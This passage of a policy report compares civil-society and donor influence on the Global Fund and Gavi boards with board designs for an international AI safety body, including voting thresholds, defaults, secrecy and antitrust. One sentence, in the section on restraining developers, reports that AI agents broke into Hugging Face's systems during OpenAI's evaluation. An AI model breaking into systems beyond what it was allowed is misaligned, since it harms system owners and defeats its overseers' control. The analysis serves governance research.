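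The formula gives existing donors considerable control over new ones. According to Garmaise's *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board*, seven countries without representation, among them China, India and Russia, had given $503.6 million by 2016. Russia alone had given $317 million. When the board created a non-voting seat for such countries in November 2017, a draft proposal would have guaranteed any donor that gave $50 million in each of two rounds a place in a voting group. The version the donors adopted four months later required $200 million over the two rounds. Six of the seven countries had announced pledges for 2017 to 2019, and none of the pledges exceeded $20 million.

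A country can also join a voting group without meeting the threshold if the group accepts it as "like-minded". All donors that take part in governance must sign a declaration of commitment to the fund's principles. The declaration might discourage a donor from using its seat against the fund's mission, but it can't make the donor pay.

### What Washington wanted from Gavi

The dispute between the United States and Gavi concerned thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in multi-dose vaccine vials. Anti-vaccine groups have long linked it to autism, but many studies have found no safety problem. *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that about 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain it. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said the United States would stop funding Gavi, which he accused of ignoring safety. KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes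 $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* notes that he gave no evidence.

In October, Gavi (2025) still listed the United States as sharing a donor seat on the board with Australia and South Korea. At the December meeting, a board member not named in the minutes indicated that the United States would suspend its funding and Gavi's access to a US credit line of up to $1 billion unless Gavi changed its vaccines. Anne Schuchat, who chairs the Programme and Policy Committee, replied that Gavi followed the highest evidence-based standards and that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety in multi-dose vials.

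By January the United States was off the board. Ravelo (2026), in *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*, quoted a Gavi spokesperson as saying that donors allot their seats according to financial commitments for each strategy period, and that the United States had pledged nothing. The donors kept all five of their seats, and Australia and South Korea moved into Germany's group, which also includes Ireland and Luxembourg (Gavi, *Appointment of Board and Committee Members*, 2026).

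Within a week of Ravelo's article, a US official and a Gavi spokesperson confirmed that US funding now depended on phasing out thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative (Reuters, *US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative*, 2026). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told NPR that it would otherwise "withhold future new funding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Gavi first responded that its board would make such decisions and that thimerosal was safe, according to a June report by the radio station Hit 96.7.

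In May Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that Gavi was moving away from vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. Gavi's *Report to the Board* (2026), a paper for the July meeting, presented a faster switch to the hexavalent vaccine, which protects against six diseases and does not contain thimerosal. The paper argued on commercial grounds that a more ambitious demand forecast would encourage manufacturers to lower their prices.

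On 29 July the US government released all the money Congress had approved for Gavi in 2025 and 2026. HHS said that in return Gavi had agreed to make every effort to replace four kinds of mercury-containing vaccine. It said Gavi had already stopped promoting and buying COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, cut staff in Geneva and reduced funding for partners, including WHO. Gavi could not pass any of the American money to WHO.

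This looks like capture, because a funder used money to push for a change in vaccines on grounds that the scientific evidence does not support. The $600 million was about 6% of Gavi's budget for 2026 to 2030 and three times the $200 million the board had cut from its outbreak stockpile forecast in December, so Gavi had good reason to compromise.

Gavi gave a different account, telling Sassmannshausen that it had begun supporting the newer vaccines in 2023 and that a shortage of money had held them back. The newer vaccines protect against more diseases or strains, so Gavi also had medical reasons to want them. Any change would still need the board's approval and would depend on demand from countries, manufacturing capacity and price. Gavi planned to keep paying for WHO's work, using other donors' contributions. Congress had also been pressing the administration to release the money, so the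 concessions may not have been decisive.

How much Gavi gave up will depend on the timing. If countries lose cheap multi-dose vials before manufacturers can supply enough replacements, Washington will have got what it wanted, to the detriment of children who need vaccines. If Gavi switches at the pace it would have chosen with more money, the condition will have changed little except the public explanation for the switch.

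The United States kept some influence after losing its seat. It got these commitments from Gavi while it had no vote, and HHS announced that it "expects to resume its place on the Gavi Board". In early August, KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a page KFF keeps up to date, still described the country as ineligible.

The Global Fund's formula would have been more lenient with such a donor. Suppose a country that normally provides a third of the public money pledges nothing for one round, while the others give as much as before. Its earlier payments would still count, so its share would be roughly 17% to 20%, depending on whether the weights apply to shares or to dollars, which is enough to guarantee its seat. After a second such round its share would be about 7% to 9%, still above the normal minimum. The country could therefore withhold money as leverage while still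 voting, perhaps for six years. Gavi's rule prevents this, but it also removes a large donor from the meetings where other members could argue with it.

Withholding money isn't always capture. The donors that froze their payments to the Global Fund during the 2011 crisis used the same kind of pressure as Washington did, but they wanted the fund to protect its money, which was also in the fund's interest.

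### The Gates Foundation's seats

The Gates Foundation sat on nine of the 18 boards that Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée studied, more than any other organisation. WHO sat on eight and the World Bank on six. The foundation has its own vote at Gavi and shares one with other private foundations at the Global Fund.

The foundation could have influence well beyond those votes. A funder that sits on many boards can promote the same priorities on each, and it may pay for the work of other members. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée note that money from governments, companies and philanthropists has helped large NGOs such as Save the Children and PATH establish themselves. A member whose organisation hopes for a grant from the foundation may hesitate to oppose it on an unrelated question. Fifteen people in the study sat on at least two of the boards, which suggests that the same small circle makes many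 of the decisions.

The safeguards are weak. The foundation's member was not among those who withdrew from the December 2025 votes at Gavi, and a recusal rule at one institution can't address the influence gained by sitting on nine boards. But the number of seats does not show that the foundation got its way. Few organisations have both the money and the technical staff to serve on so many boards, and WHO's presence on almost as many did not make it dominant. Jung's study of Gavi during the pandemic is also some evidence against simple control by any one powerful member.

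### Do the seats lend legitimacy to decisions made elsewhere?

Critics of these partnerships worry less about NGOs taking over a board than about a board using NGOs to look more accountable than it is. In 2004 the health-policy researchers Buse and Harmer wrote that "a northern elite wields power through its domination of governing bodies" and through a language of partnership that discourages criticism. Doyle and Patel warned that a main effect of civil-society participation might be to give public-private partnerships undue legitimacy.

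If that is right, we would expect the partnerships to advertise civil society's involvement while its representatives change very little. Such advertising is easy to find. Gavi, for example, has claimed that civil society's role in its governance helps keep it transparent, accountable and responsive. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée found no evidence in the partnerships' public documents that civil society had direct and substantial influence on global decisions. But such documents rarely record who persuaded whom, so this is weak evidence that civil society had no such influence.

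The thimerosal agreement fits the critics' account better. The US government discussed vaccine changes directly with Gavi and announced the result before the board had completed the necessary approvals. Civil society would have at most one vote on those approvals. In December its board member had withdrawn from the decision on the pace of the programme for the hexavalent vaccine, which later became central to the agreement.

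Defenders of the seats can point to dual-track financing, because the delegations could not have drafted its options from outside the board's committees. But most of what civil society has won with its seats concerns who may take part and who may receive grants. There is much less evidence that civil-society members have changed the prices the funds pay for vaccines, how donors divide their seats or the conditions a large donor attaches to its money. The critics are therefore most persuasive about money and markets, and the defenders about participation.

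The public record contains more evidence of donors steering the boards through money than of NGOs steering them through civil-society seats. A board can exclude an NGO or a company from a vote, but it has no comparable way to deal with a donor that refuses to pay. The influence of industry and the Gates Foundation is harder to rank. Washington published its conditions in press releases, and NGO delegations publish reports on what they asked for, but a company or foundation that got its way in a private call would leave little evidence.

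## Does this experience carry over to a body that oversees frontier AI?

The Global Fund and Gavi boards are a fair guide to a body that shares out the benefits of AI, but a much poorer one to a body that restrains developers. The two funds had money that countries wanted, and people with HIV already had organisations that could fill a seat. Four efforts to govern AI have also given people outside government a place, but none could vote to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

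### What four AI bodies have tried

| Body | Who took part from outside government | What they could decide | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Experts from universities, companies, charities and trade unions, some of them on a steering committee | Research projects and reports | Part of the OECD's work on AI since 2024 |
| Partnership on AI | Companies and non-profits, with half the board each | The organisation's own projects and guidance | Still active |
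| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Nearly 1,000 participants | Nothing directly, but they could comment on drafts | Published in July 2025 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, and more than 1,000 organisations at the first Dialogue | The panel's findings | Next Dialogue in May 2027 |

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020. Its experts worked on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, while a council of ministers made the final decisions. The experts represented only themselves, so one who worked for a charity had no constituency to consult or report back to. No civil-society group made a prominent exit, perhaps because so few decisions depended on the experts' reports. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.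 Civil society has an advisory council on digital policy there, but no vote.

The Partnership on AI came closest to parity. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its board had equal numbers of company and non-company directors. One of the first non-company directors was Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit. Both Amodei and OpenAI would belong on the industry side today, so an AI body would have to check periodically whether its members still fit their seats.

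Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. On joining, it warned in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles needed binding safeguards to back them up. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that their joint papers were of little use to a group that wanted an outright ban on facial recognition.

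Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that the partnership worked closely with companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. Outsiders could hardly check this, because the partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a paper. The board's chair, Eric Horvitz, also worked for Microsoft. Access Now's letter is one group's account, and many other non-profits stayed. But half the seats on a board give little influence if the board has no authority over the companies, and Access Now's main complaint was that the companies had not changed.

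The EU code of practice had more legal weight. It sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act, and independent experts led the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had privileged access. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most civil-society groups were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The European Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and that everyone in the process could comment on each draft.

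That is a reasonable defence of meeting the companies, but it doesn't explain why civil society couldn't have had equivalent workshops. The early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third made this optional. The timing fits the campaigners' complaint, but the chairs may have made the change for legal reasons, since the AI Act ties these duties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Signing was voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

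The UN reserved no seats for civil society or industry on its scientific panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their reports must be "non-prescriptive" and exclude military uses. The Assembly appointed them from more than 2,600 candidates by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States cast one of the two opposing votes.

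The rejected plan in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) called for a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Industry and civil society would each have had a separate advisory council, and up to three experts with industry ties could have joined each working group. A council of 40 governments could have changed the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly's resolution does not ban industry ties, create advisory councils or give governments this power.

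The Global Dialogue was more open but made no decisions. Stakeholders could apply to co-chair its thematic sessions (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*), and Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership on AI's chief executive, co-led the safety session (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two hours for governments in the opening day's plenary, followed by a one-hour multi-stakeholder segment.

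In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions welcomed the meeting as a beginning, but said that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that groups like theirs had few chances to engage governments directly. They asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who could not attend or speak to contribute.

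These complaints resemble those about understaffed delegations at the Global Fund and Gavi, and they support the finding from those two bodies that getting into the discussion early matters. They provide little evidence about voting, because nobody at the Dialogue had a vote. Its formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condenses that summary into four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the need to close gaps in computing power and skills.

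Safety was a weaker area of agreement. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found that governments' statements contained little about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. Governments also split over human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned but the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not. The most useful recurring theme was access to the technology, the function on which Gavi and the Global Fund have the most to teach.

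### Restraining parties that can refuse

The two funds can attach conditions because countries want their money. Once the Global Fund made eligibility depend on its requirements for national committees, a government that ignored them risked losing its grant. A safety body would instead ask developers and governments to give something up, and many of them could decline to take part.

Bayer (2025) argues in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a physical or technological bottleneck. She gives the example of ICANN, a multistakeholder body that coordinates the internet's domain names and can make a domain stop working. She doubts that computing power, data or code would serve as well for AI, because others can create, steal or copy them. She instead proposes an artificial bottleneck, a central register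 of the interfaces through which other software uses the most capable models. The body could suspend access for anyone who broke the rules.

The register would leave a large gap because models that a company uses only internally might never appear on it. Amodei's plan covers those models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so while OpenAI was evaluating them. Bayer herself accepts that a highly capable system could act through people without using such an interface.

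The effect of voting rules also changes, because it depends on what happens when the board reaches no decision. At a health fund, no new money is spent without a decision, so a blocking minority can stop spending. A safety body could either let a developer proceed unless the board votes to halt it, or bar the developer from proceeding until the board votes to permit it.

If such a body used the Global Fund's double two-thirds rule, a motion would need at least seven yes votes in each of two groups of ten members. If every member were equally likely to vote yes or no, each group would reach seven 17% of the time, and both would do so only 3% of the time. A board this divided would almost never halt a model that was allowed by default or permit one that was prohibited by default. If the three civil-society and community members always voted to halt, the chance of a halt would rise only from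 3% to 9%. The choice of default would therefore matter much more than those three seats.

This point weakens the health lesson considerably, because money gave the funds' rules much of their force. The best counterargument is that states accept limits when their rivals accept the same ones or when they get something in return. Most countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect their nuclear facilities, and the treaty that requires those inspections also promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many employees and some chief executives of AI developers have asked for shared limits, which few grant recipients did.

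The United States got commitments from Gavi by withholding money, however, and a government that is home to the leading developers could get more from an AI body by threatening not to take part. There are already signs that agreement would be hard. In late November a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The vote was 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 58% were in favour, so the draft would have failed under Gavi's two-thirds rule.

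### When a few companies hold the evidence

The civil-society and community delegations brought knowledge that the health boards would otherwise have lacked. Charities ran clinics, and people with HIV knew why patients missed appointments or stopped taking a medicine. Ministries, UN agencies and universities had their own data, so nobody depended on one company's account of an epidemic.

Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI had defined the threshold, announced the result and chosen the safeguard, and it was preparing to go public at the time. It may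 have done all this well, but a board member from a charity would have had little to check its account against except the views of outside testers, who also rely on developers for access.

This weakens the case that civil-society members would improve decisions about particular models, and makes the experience with vaccine makers more relevant. Gavi needs to hear from manufacturers about supply, but keeps them off its Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee. An AI body would also need information from developers without giving them control of its decisions. Bayer argues that the largest companies should have formal seats because they will lobby anyway, and a public role would make their lobbying easier to see. The dispute over the EU workshops partly supports her, since much of the resentment was about unequal access. But a seat wouldn't end private meetings. Vaccine makers have two votes at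 Gavi and still talk closely with its staff.

AIDS activism is the best argument for still including outsiders. In the late 1980s activists with no scientific training taught themselves virology and trial design, and some later joined the committees that planned US government drug trials. But researchers also needed their cooperation, because a trial fails if patients won't enrol or secretly take other drugs. AI developers depend on the public as customers, which gives people some leverage over products but very little over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

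### Information that is dangerous to share

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

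An international board would have struggled with this case. A constituency member is supposed to consult the people who chose them, and the Global Fund's developing-country NGO delegation publishes a report after each board meeting. A member who knew which algorithm was weak could not have discussed it with constituents or published it, while a member who did not know could not have judged whether the companies were moving fast enough. The health boards also keep secrets, such as vaccine prices and the names of job candidates, but a leak there usually costs money or embarrasses someone, whereas even a hint about a cryptographic weakness could help attackers find it.

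This point weakens the health lesson for decisions about specific dangers, though it may affect fewer decisions than one striking case suggests. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. A body could have discussed those findings with every constituency present, and most work on standards, budgets and access would be no more sensitive.

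There is also a strong case that secrecy makes outside representation more necessary. Two companies and one government decided what the rest of the world would learn, although people everywhere rely on the same cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. On 30 November Anthropic described a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, but independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency urged that encryption upgrades be sped up immediately, while it and other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

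A board with wider membership might have asked for a clearer warning. It would also have included more people who could leak, and the companies had good reason to keep that number small. The companies said they were moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Hospitals and banks had no say in the timing, and any that started later would be exposed for longer.

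### Models that change within weeks

The cryptography findings also show how quickly a board's information could go out of date. When Anthropic published its July results, it could say they affected no system in use. The joint statement came 130 days later, which is shorter than the usual gap between ordinary meetings of the Global Fund's board.

The existing AI bodies are slower still. The 2027 Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), 300 days after the Geneva session ended. Three of the 90-day waiting periods Amodei proposed would fit in that gap, as would 21 of the 14-day periods Anthropic has adopted for itself. The EU code took more than nine months to draft and missed its May 2025 deadline. During the drafting, models that reason step by step before answering went from a novelty to a standard product.

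According to the health evidence, the civil-society and community seats caused little of the boards' delay, and nothing about AI changes that finding. But delay would have more serious consequences at an AI safety body. When a fund decides late about a purchasing platform, some countries pay more for medicines for a while. If a safety body allowed three weeks for consultation, as the Global Fund does, a 14-day waiting period would end first, and the model could be in use before the members had their instructions.

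Some decisions can be made more slowly than new models are developed. A board could settle in advance what counts as a dangerous capability and who may act on it, as legislatures do with most safety law, and constituencies could take as long as they needed to agree on these rules. The Global Fund's expedited process for COVID-19 decisions offers some support for this. But the rules may become outdated quickly. If a new model is dangerous in a way the rules don't cover, the board would have to decide what to do, and it may not be ready to meet.

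### An affected community of everyone

A diagnosis largely determines who belongs to the constituency behind the Global Fund's Communities seat, and people with HIV had organised long before the seat existed. A general-purpose AI model could affect anybody, and the people whom a future accident might harm have no equivalent of a patients' association.

In the read-out from the five coalitions in Geneva, Global Network Initiative asked for special attention to Indigenous Peoples, small-scale food providers, workers, women and girls, LGBTIQ+ people and young people, among others. Women and young people alone make up well over half the world's population. All of these groups have reasons to want a voice, but no single board member could consult them all, and they would not always agree. People waiting for a medicine that AI might help discover could want faster development, while those who expect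 to lose their jobs could want slower development.

Civil society might have a mandate problem as well. The five coalitions want AI governance to rest on international human rights law. Bayer proposes leaving human rights out of the founding agreement so that governments with very different values can join. A charity chosen to represent everyone would have to take a side on this, and some governments would say it represented only people who shared its politics.

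This point weakens the health lesson most, at least for a seat like the Global Fund's Communities seat. It matters less for ordinary civil-society seats, since their NGO members never claimed to share a diagnosis with the people they served. If everyone is affected, governments also have a better claim to speak for the affected than they had in the early years of AIDS.

The Global Fund shows that a seat can be useful even when some of the people it is meant for can't fill it. Young children at risk of malaria could never form a delegation, but the fund kept its Communities seat and people with HIV filled it. An AI body could start with people whom AI has already harmed, such as victims of AI-assisted fraud, though their concerns may differ from those of people worried about a catastrophe. It could also choose members by lottery instead of through organisations, as the organisers of a global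 citizens' assembly on climate change did in 2021 when they picked 100 people from around the world. Members chosen by lottery would owe nothing to a funder, but they would have no constituency to brief them or to replace them if they did badly.

### Could company seats break competition law?

Vaccine makers can sit on Gavi's board without much legal trouble because Gavi is a buyer, and they recuse themselves from decisions about which vaccines to fund. AI developers on a safety body's board might have to vote on how fast they and their rivals may develop new models. Competition law in most large economies forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

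On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the United States, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The filing does not show that the claim has merit, but a formal, recorded vote by developers to extend a waiting period would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements do.

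Two US Supreme Court cases suggest that good intentions would not be enough to avoid competition claims. In 1978 the court held that a professional society could not defend its ban on price competition among its engineers by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The society had claimed that cheap work would endanger the public. Ten years later the court considered a dispute over a vote at a private association that writes fire-safety codes. A maker of steel conduit (the piping that protects electrical wires) and its allies had recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the steel company was not immune from a competition claim, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

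A problem like the second case could arise on an AI board. Developers could use a safety vote to hold back a rival, and might sincerely believe its model was dangerous. Gavi's solution, recusal, works badly here. Each developer gains or loses from a decision about any other, so all of them would have to withdraw from the decisions where the board most needed their knowledge.

The companies can also cooperate on safety by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their publicly available models in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Sharing test results carries less legal risk than agreeing on when to train or release a model, because each company still makes its own decisions. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,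 has said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Competition law thus weakens the case for copying Gavi's industry seats, but not the case for civil-society seats. The strongest counterargument is that the law mainly restricts private agreements. If governments set a waiting period by treaty and national law, developers who obey it are following the law, and US courts generally protect companies that only lobby for such a rule. This argument is stronger if developers advise and governments vote. A 2004 US law also reduces the antitrust risk for standards bodies that are open and balance participants' interests, so civil-society seats could help a body qualify. But that protection doesn't cover the companies that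 take part in the body.

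## Which board designs could an AI safety body use?

An AI safety body could have two voting groups, a mixed board of constituencies and experts, a board of states with advisory councils, or a broad assembly above a small executive. The board of states comes from a published proposal for the UN's scientific panel. The other three designs adapt existing boards, and their seat numbers are illustrative. In all four, the most important choice is what happens by default when a vote fails, because that determines whom a blocking minority protects.

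### What four dissenters can do

Suppose a board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten, and 16 agree about a model while four disagree. The table shows the result under each default if everyone votes.

| Voting rule | Yes votes needed | Training proceeds by default; 16 vote to halt it | Training needs approval; 16 vote to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double two-thirds, all four dissenters in one group | 7 in each group | Training continues | Training stays blocked |
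| Double two-thirds, dissenters in both groups | 7 in each group | Training stops | Training goes ahead |
| One two-thirds vote | 14 | Training stops | Training goes ahead |
| Simple majority | 11 | Training stops | Training goes ahead |

If a 20-member board needs a two-thirds vote in each group to act, four members of one group can block a decision that the other 16 support. They can keep a model in training if training continues until the board stops it, or hold up a model if it needs the board's approval. Blocking would take seven members under a single two-thirds vote of the whole board, and ten under a simple majority.

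Four dissenters placed at random across the 20 seats would all be in the same group only about 9% of the time. But seats would not be assigned to groups at random, and if one group consisted of governments with a stake in the same companies, its members would often dissent together.

If each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a halt, the earlier binomial method gives a 94% chance that the outcome depends on the board's default under the double two-thirds rule, 88% under a single two-thirds vote and 18% under a simple majority.

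The choice of default also determines whether policymakers must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found disagreement on this point. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they pause it. He wants tests that would convince the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

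Both kinds of proof are hard to get. A model that answers questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Cautious board members could therefore nearly always find a reason to refuse approval, as could members sympathetic to developers who wanted to avoid a halt. The less conclusive the evidence is, the more often the outcome will depend on what happens by default when the board can't agree.

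A waiting period combines the two defaults. If a board administered the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, a developer could not use its new model to help build the next one during the wait unless the board gave early permission. When the wait ended, the developer could go ahead unless the board had voted to extend it. Under the double two-thirds rule, four members of one group could block both early permission on day 30 and an extension on day 90.

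Founders who want the double two-thirds rule without its deadlocks could copy a procedure that the Global Fund keeps for choosing its Executive Director. As the Global Fund (2026) explained to its board in February, if the last remaining candidate falls short of two-thirds in either group, the threshold drops in steps:

- two-thirds of the whole board, with more than half of each group
- two-thirds of the whole board, regardless of group
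- more than half of the whole board

Four dissenters in one group would lose at the first of these steps, since the 16 members in favour would include six of the ten in their own group. Five dissenters in one group would lose one round later. The board approved these steps before it had a candidate to debate, so that members would judge the procedure on its merits.

An AI body could, for example, lower the voting threshold for extending a halt but not for lifting one. The Global Fund's experience is a limited guide here, because a deadlock over a model always benefits someone, whereas every constituency loses if the fund has no director.

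### Two voting groups

This design divides the board between host states and everyone else. Host states are countries where frontier developers are headquartered, or where companies make or run a large share of the world's AI chips.

| Group | Who fills the seats | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Host group | Host states | 10 |
| Wider group | Other states, chosen by region | 7 |
| Wider group | Civil society | 2 |
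| Wider group | Affected communities | 1 |
| No vote | AI developers, chip and cloud companies, the UN's scientific panel, the Chair, the Vice-Chair and the chief executive | 0 |

As at the Global Fund, a motion would need seven votes in each group, and the civil-society and community members would need one ally to block it.

The definition of a host state would be the hardest part to negotiate, because whether chip factories or data centres count would determine which countries could block decisions. If only the United States and China qualified, a two-thirds majority of the group would require both, so each would have a veto. In a group of ten, the two voting together would still need two allies to block a decision.

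Civil-society organisations would register in one of two constituencies, one for richer countries and one for poorer countries. Each constituency would elect a member and an alternate for two years. The board would set minimum standards for these elections, as the Global Fund's by-laws allow its board to do.

Companies would have no vote. The Global Fund's private-sector member votes with the donors, but an AI developer in the same position would be voting on its rivals' products, which would create competition-law risks. Company representatives could speak, submit evidence and answer questions, but would leave the room when the board discussed a competitor's confidential data.

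The best argument for this design is that governments might join a body that uses it. The United States voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel with no binding powers, so it is unlikely to join a body in which other countries could outvote it on decisions about an American AI model. Poorer countries would also gain a veto, which they don't have over decisions made in Washington or Beijing. Donors and recipients have both stayed on the Global Fund's board under this rule for more than 20 years.

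The Global Fund is an imperfect analogy because its two groups usually both want money to reach programmes. In an AI safety body, host states would often want a model to go ahead, while the wider group would share more of the risk than of the profit. The host group's veto would matter most if training proceeded by default, because it could block a decision to stop, and the wider group's would matter most if training needed approval.

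A milder version would require only a majority of each group. This was the original idea for the Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), which pays for local work against violent extremism. Its founding document put donors, companies and foundations in one group, and recipient countries and NGOs in the other. According to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), the secretariat later proposed a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity". On a 20-seat AI board, a majority of each group would be six votes. Five members of a group could then block a motion, so the civil-society and community members would need two allies to block one.

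### A mixed board with unaffiliated experts

An AI body could copy Gavi's board, where unaffiliated members hold a third of the votes and everyone votes in a single pool.

| Who fills the seat | Votes |
|---|---|
| Host states | 5 |
| Other states | 7 |
| Civil society | 2 |
| Affected communities | 1 |
| National AI safety institutes | 1 |
| AI companies | 2 |
| Unaffiliated experts | 9 |
| **Total** | **27** |

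A motion would need two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 18 if everyone votes, and ten members could block it. The civil-society and community members would need seven allies to do so, so their influence would depend mostly on persuasion.

Companies would vote on budgets, general standards and access to technology, but would withdraw from decisions about particular models. That would leave 25 votes, with 17 needed to pass a motion. The nine experts together could then block any decision about a model, because the other members would have only 16 votes. Whoever chooses the experts would therefore have a large say in the board's most important decisions.

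Gavi's board appoints its own unaffiliated members. If an AI board did the same, its first members could shape it for years. It would be safer for an outside body, such as the UN's scientific panel, to draw up a shortlist after an open call, and for the board to vote on the names.

The founders would also need a strict definition of "unaffiliated". Gavi's definition (people who serve in a personal capacity and represent no constituency) would not by itself exclude an engineer from an AI company. The members of the UN's scientific panel also serve in a personal capacity, yet four of the 40 have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the stricter Oxford proposal for that panel, Morse and colleagues would have barred current employees of governments and companies, and anyone earning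 significant consulting fees from them, from the main expert committee, but would have admitted former employees.

Civil-society constituencies would choose their own board members, subject to a check by a governance committee. Gavi drafted a rule that would help these members take on leading roles. Under it, a committee's chair, like the board's Vice-Chair, has an alternate argue and vote for the constituency. A civil-society member could then chair the committee on standards while the alternate represented their constituency.

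The best argument for a mixed board is that its members bring useful knowledge. Experts who represent nobody can change their minds during a meeting without asking a ministry or a membership for permission, and companies can explain what a proposed standard would cost before the board adopts it. The Global Fund's surveys suggest that members who put their constituency first are a lasting problem, which is a reason to include some members without a constituency. But Gavi is still planning the outside evaluation of its board, and until that evaluation is finished there is little evidence that unaffiliated members behave better.

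### A board of states with advisory councils

In a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Morse and colleagues recommended that governments vote and everyone else advise. They designed this arrangement for a panel that writes scientific reports.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Council of states | 40 governments, elected by the UN General Assembly for three years | Approves the experts, any budget and the annual report |
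| Expert committee | 15 to 20 independent experts | Writes the annual report by consensus |
| Industry council | Large and small developers, and companies that use AI | Comments on drafts |
| Civil-society council | Civil-society groups | Comments on drafts |

Each region would get three or four of the 40 seats, and the rest would be open to any country. Morse and colleagues also wanted a norm that the leading AI countries always sit on the council, since the panel would lose credibility without them.

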